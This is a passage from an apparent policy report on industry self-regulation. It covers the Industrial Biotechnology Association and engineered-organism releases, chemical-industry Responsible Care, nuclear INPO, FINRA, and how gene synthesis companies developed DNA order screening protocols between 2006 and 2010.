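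The new chairman, Jerry Caulder, named payment for health care, intellectual property, the backlog of patent applications and the release of engineered organisms as key issues for the industry. Biotechnology companies were waiting years for the Patent and Trademark Office to decide on their applications. In October 1988, Godown offered the IBA's help in training the examiners, as The Scientist's *Association Briefs* reported. The offer was constructive but also self-interested. In 1992 the IBA sent an agenda to the platform committees of both main parties. Hoke's *Biotech Association Presses Agenda As National Elections Near* reports that the most visible items were health care reform and, again, patents.

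### Bacteria on a roof in Oakland

The release of engineered organisms caused the industry's first public scandal. Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein on which ice crystals form. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a small company in Oakland, California, removed the gene for this protein and hoped to sell the altered bacteria as Frostban, a spray to protect crops from light frosts. The idea came from the same line of university research as the potato trial that a federal judge had blocked in 1984. On 14 November 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, gave the company permits to spray a small plot of strawberries.

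It then came out that in February 1985 the company's researchers had already injected the bacteria into trees outdoors, on the roof of its building, to see whether they harmed the plants. EPA rules required a company to notify the agency before such a test so that it could decide whether a permit was necessary. John Bedbrook, the director of research, told a House subcommittee that his staff had not considered this a field test because they thought the trees would contain the bacteria. He said that in hindsight they should have asked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits*. EPA did not accept bark as containment. Microbes could leak out with the sap, and insects that fed on the sap could carry them away, according to Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024).

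In March 1986 EPA suspended the permit and proposed a fine of $20,000. It accused the company of knowingly falsifying its application by leaving out that one of the trees had developed a canker. The agency later reduced the charge to a failure to report the test conditions adequately, withdrew the claim that the bacteria had made the trees ill, and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Gives Genetics Firm Go-Ahead for Outdoor Bacteria Tests* (1986), cut the fine to $13,000. The company repeated the tests indoors, and in September EPA said outdoor testing could go ahead if the company found a site.

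The company had trouble finding a site for the trial. Monterey County, where the strawberries were, had banned it in February, partly because EPA and the state had approved it without telling the county. The company finally sprayed a plot elsewhere in California in April 1987, in front of hundreds of reporters and protesters.

The breach resembled the one at the University of California, San Francisco, eight years earlier. In both cases researchers went ahead without permission they might have obtained, and no one showed that the public had been in danger. The university's scientists were told there would be no further action, whereas the company lost its permit for about half a year and had to repeat the work. The suspension and the publicity must have hurt the company far more than the fine, which was trivial beside the $900 million a year that some in the industry hoped frost-control products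 would earn.

Godown called EPA's penalty "very stiff", but he was relieved that the agency had not treated the matter as beyond repair. His advice to the industry, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules*, was "When in doubt, call EPA". When the trial was about to go ahead in 1987, an IBA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *EPA Expected Today to Again OK Altered Bacteria Test in State*, that the association was pleased. Neither man mentioned any IBA inquiry or discipline. The press coverage does not identify Advanced Genetic Sciences as an IBA member, so the case is evidence about restraint in the industry at large, but only weak evidence about how the association treated its own members.

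### The Coordinated Framework

The government was already working on a broader answer by the time of the Oakland affair. In February 1984 the staff of a House subcommittee chaired by Albert Gore had reported that federal agencies lacked the expertise to judge releases of live engineered organisms. They wanted EPA to do more and the RAC to stop reviewing private projects under the voluntary scheme. That spring the White House set up a working group, and on 26 June 1986 it published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology.

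The Framework divided the work among existing agencies by product. The EPA took pesticides and many microbes, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) took plants and animal vaccines, and the FDA took medicines and food. The Framework identified the categories of organism that seemed risky enough to regulate and provided a quicker review for the rest. Congress did not have to pass new laws because the agencies relied on older ones, written when biotechnology was barely known.

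The IBA studied the Framework for three months and announced its support. The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies `flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* reported that the association also asked for clearer definitions, some exemptions and changes to USDA's proposals. Jeremy Rifkin, the best-known critic of the technology, sued to stop the Framework. He said industry's comfort with it showed that the rules were industry's own, approved by the administration. David Kingsbury, who had led the working group, denied that industry had any direct input and said that many scientists thought the rules were too strict.

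Industry complained when it disliked a rule. According to The Scientist's *Industry Briefs*, EPA once showed its scientific advisers a draft of new biotechnology regulations at a December meeting, and the IBA and a rival association both quickly issued angry press releases. This makes Rifkin's picture of an agency that wrote whatever rules industry wanted look too simple, though it does not settle who shaped the 1986 Framework.

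### Why companies wanted a regulator

*Enforcement of Regulations* (Rogers, Glass and colleagues, 1989), the transcript of a panel with industry representatives and environmental lawyers and scientists, contains Godown's fullest explanation. He said industry had learned long ago that the public will not accept a product until a government body has independently reviewed and approved it. Biotechnology companies, which had already persuaded investors, still had to persuade customers.

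David Glass, a vice president of Biotechnica Agriculture, added a more immediate reason: companies need land for field tests, and early trials had failed because people nearby opposed them, as in Monterey County. His company had since shown that it could win local support if it handled a proposal properly. Glass thought the federal reviews were adequate for small trials and saw a role for state governments, provided they did not repeat the federal work.

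Companies also wanted to know which rules applied to them. Before 1986 nobody could be sure which agency would claim authority over a new product, and some companies took advantage of the uncertainty. The legal scholar Fogelman describes how Agracetus, which wanted to test genetically engineered tobacco plants outdoors, took its proposal to USDA while the RAC was still considering it. Required environmental procedures were slowing the RAC's review, and Agracetus had to plant the tobacco by mid-May. The company's chairman was Ronald Cape, the former IBA president.

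The IBA's companies wanted federal agencies to rule on their products, but under existing laws. When an audience member asked about a new law written for biotechnology, Godown opposed the idea. He said every legislator would add something to the bill until it became a "tremendous Christmas tree", and companies would then wait years for the courts to interpret it. He also opposed an EPA plan to have regional or local committees review experiments, since companies might shop around for the easiest one, and he hoped that experience would allow existing regulations to be reduced.

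The environmentalists on the panel thought this left too much out. Margaret Mellon of the National Wildlife Federation said that the Framework did not cover engineered animals such as fish, which might drive out native species. Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund objected that USDA was supposed to both promote and regulate biotechnology, much the same complaint that critics had made about NIH. She preferred a new law, with EPA in charge of releases. Edward Lee Rogers, Rifkin's lawyer, said that an institution without NIH money could still do non-commercial recombinant DNA research, and that EPA might well not regulate it. If he was right, part of the gap that Javits and Kennedy had written about was still open more than a decade later.

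Glass made one fair point in reply, that a university scientist could test a new chemical pesticide on less than ten acres without asking EPA but needed a review to test a biological one. In that respect the government was treating biotechnology more strictly than the older technology it might replace.

### No safety rule of its own

Neither Godown's remarks to the panel nor the press coverage of the IBA between 1986 and 1993 describes the association writing a safety code for its members, inspecting them or punishing a company. Reporters might have missed an internal code. But when Godown spoke to environmental lawyers about why the public should trust his industry, he talked about government review, although he would have had good reason to mention any policing of members by the IBA.

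The Industrial Biotechnology Association probably came closest to self-governance in food. According to an *Industry Briefs* item in The Scientist, it worked with the International Life Sciences Institute, a scientific body that food companies support, to organise a council of 30 companies, with officers from firms such as McCormick and Monsanto. In 1990 the council published a long report, *Biotechnologies and Food*, which proposed questions for deciding whether a genetically modified food was safe. Using the report was voluntary for companies and regulators.

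The IBA was a trade association, and making rules was not its job, so it would be unfair to fault it for lax ones. Its history therefore does not show whether a consortium of companies that sets out to write a strict safety standard will succeed. The companies' own conduct is better evidence on stringency. Some of them asked NIH for permission when they had no legal duty to do so, and at least one failed to get legally required permission from EPA.

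The IBA's history is more useful on legitimacy. In arguing that the public would accept a product only after an outside body had reviewed it, Godown in effect admitted that companies vouching for one another would not be enough. An accident or scandal at one firm could also turn people against the whole industry, which is a good reason for an industry to police its members. The IBA left that policing to the government. One advantage, as the Advanced Genetic Sciences case shows, was that EPA could suspend a permit whether or not the offender belonged to an association.

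### The merger

The IBA represented only part of the industry. The Association of Biotechnology Companies (ABC), also based in Washington, included smaller companies, universities and independent research institutes, and charged lower dues. Some organisations belonged to both. One July, the IBA proposed a merger, but the two sides gave up after a summer of talks because they could not agree on equal representation for their members. The Scientist's *Association Briefs* reported that the ABC then suggested quarterly joint meetings. Godown thought this "improbable" and expected the two to work together less than before.

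The two associations tried again a few years later, and in January 1993 their leaders announced a merger into the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO). BioCentury's *Often fractious IBA, ABC to merge* (1993) lists 150 members for the IBA and 340 for the ABC, but some belonged to both, so BIO had somewhat fewer than 490. This time the leaders had a plan for representation. Holzman reported in the trade newspaper BioWorld that BIO's board would have 33 seats, with a third for big companies and a third for emerging ones. Both memberships approved the merger unanimously, and it took effect on 1 July.

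One of the main attractions of merging was having a single voice in Washington. On the day they announced the plan, the heads of the two associations sent a joint letter to President-elect Bill Clinton. They chose Carl Feldbaum, a senator's former chief of staff with no direct experience of biotechnology, to run BIO. He said in BioWorld's *Final ratification of merger imminent* that he wanted BIO to be a model trade association, "state of the art" in how it responded to its members, the administration and Congress.

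## How industry bodies in chemicals, nuclear power and finance enforced their rules

The Industrial Biotechnology Association left government to police its members, but industry bodies in chemicals, nuclear power and finance did some of the policing themselves. Their powers and results differed widely.

### Why a firm keeps or breaks a shared promise

Suppose the firms in an industry form a club and promise to follow a safety code. A firm that looks only at its own accounts will comply when

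*c* ≤ *p* × *F* + *b*

Here *c* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that somebody catches a violation, *F* is the penalty, and *b* is the benefit of membership that a firm gets only if it complies. This excludes the club's reputation, because free-riders also benefit from it unless the club expels them.

In a hypothetical club, complying with the rules costs each member $2 million a year. The club's reputation is worth $3 million a year to each member, through easier permits and fewer protests. The club also runs workshops that save $200,000 a year for members that apply what they learn. If nobody checks, a member that complies gains $1.2 million a year from belonging and a member that cheats gains $3 million. The club then tries audits, a $500,000 fine, and a two-year expulsion, which costs the offender $6 million in lost reputation.

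| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance of being caught | Penalty | Expected penalty plus benefit | Does a firm spend $2 million to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | none | $0.2 million | No |
| Audits and a fine | 40% | $0.5 million | $0.4 million | No |
| Audits, a fine and expulsion | 40% | $6.5 million | $2.8 million | Yes |
| Weaker audits, a fine and expulsion | 20% | $6.5 million | $1.5 million | No |

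Audits do little to enforce the rules if they miss most violations or if the penalty is light. A voluntary club cannot impose a penalty much greater than the value of membership, because a member can resign. Membership may not be worth much, since firms can enjoy many of the collective benefits, such as the results of lobbying, without joining, as Jennifer Nash points out in her work on trade association codes.

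American competition law further limits the penalties industry bodies can impose, since rivals that jointly punish a firm may look like a cartel. Robert Pitofsky warned in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, written when he chaired the Federal Trade Commission, that self-regulation gives companies a chance to damage rivals they cannot beat in the market. He also thought rigid readings of the law should not block well-meant schemes.

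Managers weigh more than financial costs and benefits. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe informal pressures that might make a club work without formal penalties, though evidence is needed to show whether they are strong enough. A chief executive may be ashamed to have the worst record among their peers, which adds to *F*. Members may learn cheaper ways to comply, which lowers *c*. Staff may also come to share the code's values.

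The club may also attract mainly firms with poor records, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the club's good name is worth $1 million a year to a firm with a clean record and $5 million to a firm with a history of leaks. If dues and paperwork cost $2 million, only the firm with the leaks will join. Once outsiders notice who the members are, the good name loses its value for all of them. A club can prevent this by checking firms before admitting them, or by enforcing the code well enough to deter firms that don't intend to improve.

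### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

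The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. These specified what companies had to organise, but not what results they had to achieve. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by the time King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

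In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group tested the promise to keep the public informed by telephoning 192 participating facilities and asking nine questions about their policies. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information that the programme required.

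King and Lenox measured pollution using the reports of toxic emissions that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions departed from that estimate.

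Large and well-known companies were more likely to take part in Responsible Care, as expected of firms with a reputation to protect. So were companies that polluted more than similar firms, as adverse selection predicts. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that method relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

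The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster while members kept to their earlier pace, possibly because critics turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

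Companies also choose whether to join, so a simple comparison of members and non-members may attribute to the programme problems that members already had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that should not affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a participant too, although nothing had changed locally. This method assumes that a company that cleans up one plant cannot cheaply copy the improvement at its others, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests of that assumption.

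Their data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Emissions across the sample fell by about 4 per cent a year, so participation offset more than three years of normal progress. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger), used fewer plants and found no average reduction in pollution relative to output, with increases of 7 to 9 per cent for air pollution in some versions of the calculation. The size of the harm is uncertain, but none of these estimates shows a benefit.

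The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reports that participation reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. The compliance condition plausibly explains the contrast. With no inspectors or penalties, companies probably followed the parts of the code that paid for themselves. An explosion wrecks a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, so the company recovers much of what it spends on preventing one, whereas most of the damage from routine emissions falls on other people.

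### Adding auditors

The association approved outside certification in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005. Every member had to obtain a first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. The change was close to what the critics had recommended, and it let economists compare the programme with and without independent audits.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Together these results are discouraging, although they don't rule out small improvements.

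The results may reflect what the auditors examine. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, they review a company's goals, policies and records, observe the workplace and interview employees to check whether the company follows its own procedures and the programme's requirements. A plant with high emissions can pass if its management system is well run. The auditing firms are independent and overseen by an accreditation body, but a company that fails its audit enters the council's own "Governance process". Audits therefore raised the chance of catching a missing procedure, but the trade association still controlled the penalty. Twenty-one state legislators urged the council to expel three makers of flame retardants, according to SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms*, but they could not force it to do so.

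King later became more hopeful. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the industry with introducing outside verification and a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. He cites later research in which participants were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also reports that the programme raised chemical firms' share prices by calming public concern. This benefited the members, but investors could have been reassured even if the plants had not become cleaner.

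The audits have become routine. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counted nearly 1,200 audited facilities. Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026) reported that Canada's industry association would adopt the American model.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry's equivalent of the Bhopal disaster came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though no one died. By the end of that year, the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

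INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes INPO staff as well as engineers and managers on loan from other plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. They spend about two weeks watching operators, checking equipment and reading maintenance records. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others.

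In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book that draws on well over a hundred interviews, the political scientist Joseph Rees credits INPO with transforming safety in the nuclear industry. The companies are hostages in the sense that an accident at the worst plant could close even the best one. They also share the financial risk under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. If damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay, by now more than $150 million per reactor. Executives therefore have a financial reason to embarrass careless colleagues at the annual meeting.

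The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a company money even if the public never hears of it. INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and shut it down.

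The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of peer pressure without the regulator. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. More than two years later operators were still sleeping on shift, playing video games and having rubber-band fights. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut the plant down. Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes INPO's president, Zack Pate, calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

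When INPO visited again in October 1987, it found that the company had still done little to hold its senior managers accountable. Early in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired, and the NRC did not allow a restart until 1989. INPO had noticed the decline early but had no power to make the company act, whereas the order to close did, because a utility with an idle reactor has to buy electricity elsewhere.

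The NRC was not always so firm. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

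INPO keeps its plant reports confidential because it believes operators will then speak more frankly. A campaign group sued for copies that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them. People who live beside a plant therefore cannot find out how INPO rates it. Confidentiality may well help the inspectors, but it reduces INPO's legitimacy with the people most exposed to an accident.

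### FINRA

American brokers who resign from their industry body to escape discipline cannot stay in business, because federal law requires a firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association. In practice, that association is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which some proposals for AI would copy. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and more than 600,000 brokers.

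FINRA charges its members according to their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume, and it receives no tax money. It also keeps the fines it collects but restricts how it spends them. Public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on its board.

FINRA's examiners visit every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. FINRA can demand documents and testimony, and a broker who refuses may lose the right to work in the industry. Penalties range from fines or orders to repay customers up to suspension and expulsion. The lesser penalties depend on the threat of expulsion, because a federal appeals court held in 2011 that FINRA could not sue a former member to collect an unpaid fine. Someone who has already left the industry for good can therefore decline to pay.

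The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and it can amend them on its own initiative. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also punish FINRA itself.

In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, the securities dealers' association, for failing to police its own dealers. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. Two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, had used public price data to study 100 heavily traded shares on the Nasdaq market and found that for 70 of them dealers almost never quoted a price in odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at the customers' expense. The SEC forced the association to reform, and it promised to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

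FINRA's record is mixed. In June 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine FINRA had ever imposed, for misleading customers and for failures that had locked them out of their accounts. It also ordered Robinhood to repay customers about $12.6 million. In March 2025 it fined Robinhood companies another $26 million, partly for weak controls against money laundering. The first fine was about 6 per cent of Robinhood's 2020 revenue, and the second was less than 1 per cent of its 2024 revenue. A large firm can absorb such fines, and it knows that FINRA is unlikely to expel a company with millions of customers.

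Individual brokers face a more serious threat, yet many survive misconduct. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used FINRA's disciplinary records and found that about 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, and 44 per cent of these found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Outsiders could calculate these figures only because FINRA publishes its records, and they could not do the same with INPO's ratings, which are not public.

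Other critics think FINRA has too much power. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel through a fast-track procedure, argued that a private body could not exercise government authority in this way. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not impose expulsion, its most severe penalty, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

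### What carries over to other industries

In an article for Tuck, King puts a direct penalty for violators first among the conditions for effective self-regulation, followed by clear and impartial evaluation. Responsible Care had neither for its first fifteen years. INPO and FINRA have had both, with government supplying a large part of the penalty. The NRC can close a nuclear plant, and the law stops an expelled broker from trading with the public. King and Lenox proposed that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in the result. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, suggests that most firms' willingness to comply may depend on someone forcing the rest to comply.

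The case that penalties make self-regulation work rests on one well-measured failure, in chemicals, and two partial successes with no comparison group, in nuclear power and finance. Only the chemical industry had many firms outside its programme to compare with members. All the nuclear companies joined INPO at about the same time, just as the government was tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say with much confidence how many accidents INPO prevented. Brokers had to join their industry body, so they could not be compared with non-members.

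The nuclear companies also found it unusually easy to cooperate. There were only a few dozen of them, and in the 1980s most sold electricity in protected territories at prices that state regulators set to cover their costs. A company that spent more on safety therefore lost no customers to a rival. Where firms race to bring out new products, the cost of complying includes the sales a firm loses by being late, so the penalty for breaking the rules has to be larger.

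The other obstacle is measuring compliance. Chemical plants report their emissions by law, and trades leave records, but King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. If a scheme exists to prevent a disaster that may come once in fifty years or never, a decade without one is weak evidence that its members are keeping their promises.

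## How gene synthesis companies agreed on a screening protocol, 2006–2010

On 14 June 2006 The Guardian ran a front-page story by its science correspondent, James Randerson, who had bought a fragment of smallpox DNA by mail order. Smallpox had disappeared from nature in the late 1970s, and only a few secure laboratories still held the virus. Randerson ordered a sequence with three small changes that made it harmless, and the supplier posted it to a home in London (AFP report in Trend, *Deadly viruses can be assembled with purchases over the Internet*, 2006). The supplier, VH Bio of Gateshead, did not know it had sold smallpox DNA. Its chairman, Alan Volkers, said the company did not usually screen orders of fewer than 100 DNA letters, and this one had 78 (Down To Earth, *DNA sequences of smallpox and other pathogens available online*, 2006). No regulation required VH Bio to screen orders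 of any length.

The Guardian suggested that terrorists could order consecutive stretches of the smallpox genome and join them together. The genome has about 185,000 letters, so they would need nearly 2,400 fragments of 78 letters each. The newspaper conceded that they would also need a laboratory and staff with doctorates. A scientist joked in The Register's *UK paper buys smallpox online* (2006) that a terrorist working at home would need the garage as well as the kitchen. Rob Carlson, who writes about the biotechnology industry, complained in *Comments on Mail Ordering Smallpox Genes* (2006) that the story was badly reported and added little to the debate about biological threats.

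The critics were right about the fragment, but the story also showed that a supplier could fill an order without knowing what it was. People in the field already knew this. Seven months earlier, New Scientist's *The Bioweapon Is In The Post* had found that some companies checked almost nothing about what they made or who ordered it. Morton (2006), in *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears*, thought the Guardian story showed how something routine to biologists could shock outsiders, including legislators.

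### Checks before there was a standard

In *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research network, credits the Guardian order with turning attention to DNA screening. The order cannot have been the only cause, because some companies were already screening. Blue Heron Biotechnology, which opened near Seattle in 2001, at first checked only its customers. It began checking their orders too after the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, describes this change in *Double-Edged DNA*, a 2010 essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

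Blue Heron tested a program called Blackwatch, which compared each order with the DNA of known disease organisms. If the program found a close match, a trained employee assessed the sequence's risk, confirmed the customer's identity and asked what the DNA was for. The program raised many false alarms because dangerous and harmless microbes share many "housekeeping" genes, which keep any cell running.

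By the middle of the decade many American and European suppliers had some system of this kind, though the systems differed and a few companies refused to screen at all. In the summer of 2006 Blue Heron and six other companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis to make their practices more consistent. They worked with the FBI, and by October 2007 they had a channel for reporting suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers, and it gradually stopped functioning.

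In December 2006, the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the government require suppliers to screen orders. A White House working group took up the question in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidelines instead. Officials worried that binding rules would delay legitimate research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage abroad, and they thought the technology was changing too quickly for fixed regulations. That left the companies to write the first standard.

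### Two associations and a quarrel over experts

Five German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in April 2007. A year later it held a workshop in Munich, where European and American specialists discussed a code of conduct based on what the more careful companies already did. The IASB's members agreed not to compete on biosecurity and to share the cost of a screening system. By mid-2008 they had circulated a draft for comment.

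In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers of synthetic genes, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed a different plan. Software would compare every order with a predefined list of genes related to virulence (the capacity to cause disease), and the two companies would update the list often. No expert would look at close matches. Supporters said the system would be fast and cheap because companies would not have to pay people to work out what a matching gene did.

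The cost of an expert can be roughly estimated. Tucker estimated that about 1 per cent of the market involved disease organisms. If the same share holds for orders, a company that fills 10,000 a year has about 100 to investigate. At two hours each (an invented figure), they would occupy one person for about five weeks. False alarms would increase the total, perhaps to several times as much. This is a modest expense for a company with its own laboratories and sales staff, but suppliers were competing hard on price.

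Other companies objected that the automated system would catch less than the methods they already used, and by September 2009 DNA2.0 and GENEART had backed down. The two companies began meeting secretly with other large suppliers instead of joining the IASB's project.

The IASB finished its code in early November at a second workshop, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that the code called for a molecular biologist or similar expert to assess every match. If the match was real, the company could fill the order only after people had verified that the customer was legitimate. The workshop could not agree on whether companies should also investigate what the gene did, so the code left that decision to them. Edward You, an FBI official at the meeting, said the question was not going to be settled there.

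Stephen Maurer, who later wrote *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, had helped write the code. He planned to invite every company in the industry to sign it and expected the "standards wars" to end if enough did. All five IASB members and Generay Biotech of Shanghai adopted the code. Blue Heron and GENEART declined, although both had told Lok that their own screening differed little from the code's. They objected to a Technical Expert Group that would decide the details of screening without answering directly to the companies.

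The larger companies were willing to pay experts to review their orders, but as that objection shows, they did not want experts they could not overrule to set the rules. A group of such experts would have made the code more independent than most industry standards.

### The founding of the IGSC

On 19 November 2009, about two weeks after the Cambridge workshop, five companies (Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, or IDT) announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and its Harmonized Screening Protocol. Terrill (2010), an IDT lawyer who testified for the consortium before a presidential commission on bioethics, said the companies had come together that September. He gave the FBI some of the credit, since they had realised at its conference in San Francisco that they should combine their efforts.

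The five companies claimed about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity in IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Capacity is what a company could make, which may differ from what it sells. The next day European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) described this as an 80 per cent market share, and GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, wrote that the five made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. The original claim is impressive for an industry of some 50 companies, but it came from the companies themselves, and a customer rejected by all five could try the others.

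Tucker found the IGSC protocol and the IASB code "remarkably similar" in substance. The main difference was that any company could help draft the IASB code, whereas the largest suppliers wrote the IGSC protocol in secret. The IGSC urged the whole industry to adopt the protocol and invited any company with significant gene synthesis business to join, but only members could vote on later changes. Smaller companies in Europe and the United States worried that the consortium would ignore them.

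Competition between the two groups probably prevented a weaker standard. The two biggest suppliers had set out to remove expert review, but five months later they announced a protocol that required it. The IASB's draft had given their critics a stricter alternative to support. Tucker adds that large customers also had influence, citing the drug company AstraZeneca, which already required its DNA suppliers to follow screening guidelines.

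The IASB had better plans than the IGSC for checking compliance. It intended to certify companies every year, hear complaints about those that cheated, and let those that passed display a seal on their websites. It was also considering sending companies fake orders for dangerous sequences to test their screening. These were still untested plans when Tucker wrote in the spring of 2010. The five-part IGSC protocol, as the companies announced it, includes no audit and no penalty for a member that fails to screen.

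Tucker thought companies had little reason to cheat anyway. Screening was cheap compared with their other costs, so a supplier that skipped it could hardly undercut its rivals, and there were too few illicit customers to keep a rogue company in business. In the compliance condition for a self-regulating club, this means the cost *c* was so low that even a small benefit would outweigh it. The argument is good for software screening but less convincing for expert review, which DNA2.0 and GENEART had thought expensive enough to be worth removing. A *Nature* editorial that Tucker quotes predicted that some companies would be happy to stay in the "unregulated grey area" and called the idea that customers would force them out "just a hope".

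### What the protocol requires

The protocol starts with sequence screening. A member compares the complete sequence of every gene order with the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database and with at least one large public collection of DNA sequences, such as GenBank, which NIH runs. The consortium planned to build its database from several national lists. One was the US Select Agent List, which then named 82 disease organisms and toxins that the government controls because they could be used as weapons. Another came from the Australia Group, 41 countries that coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Members also screen the proteins that the ordered DNA could produce, because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein.

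The Regulated Pathogen Database is private. Terrill explained that all its contents came from public sources, but that a single compilation might help someone misuse it. He said the consortium would give it to an appropriate authority on request. Keeping the database private is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outside scientists from checking the list for gaps.

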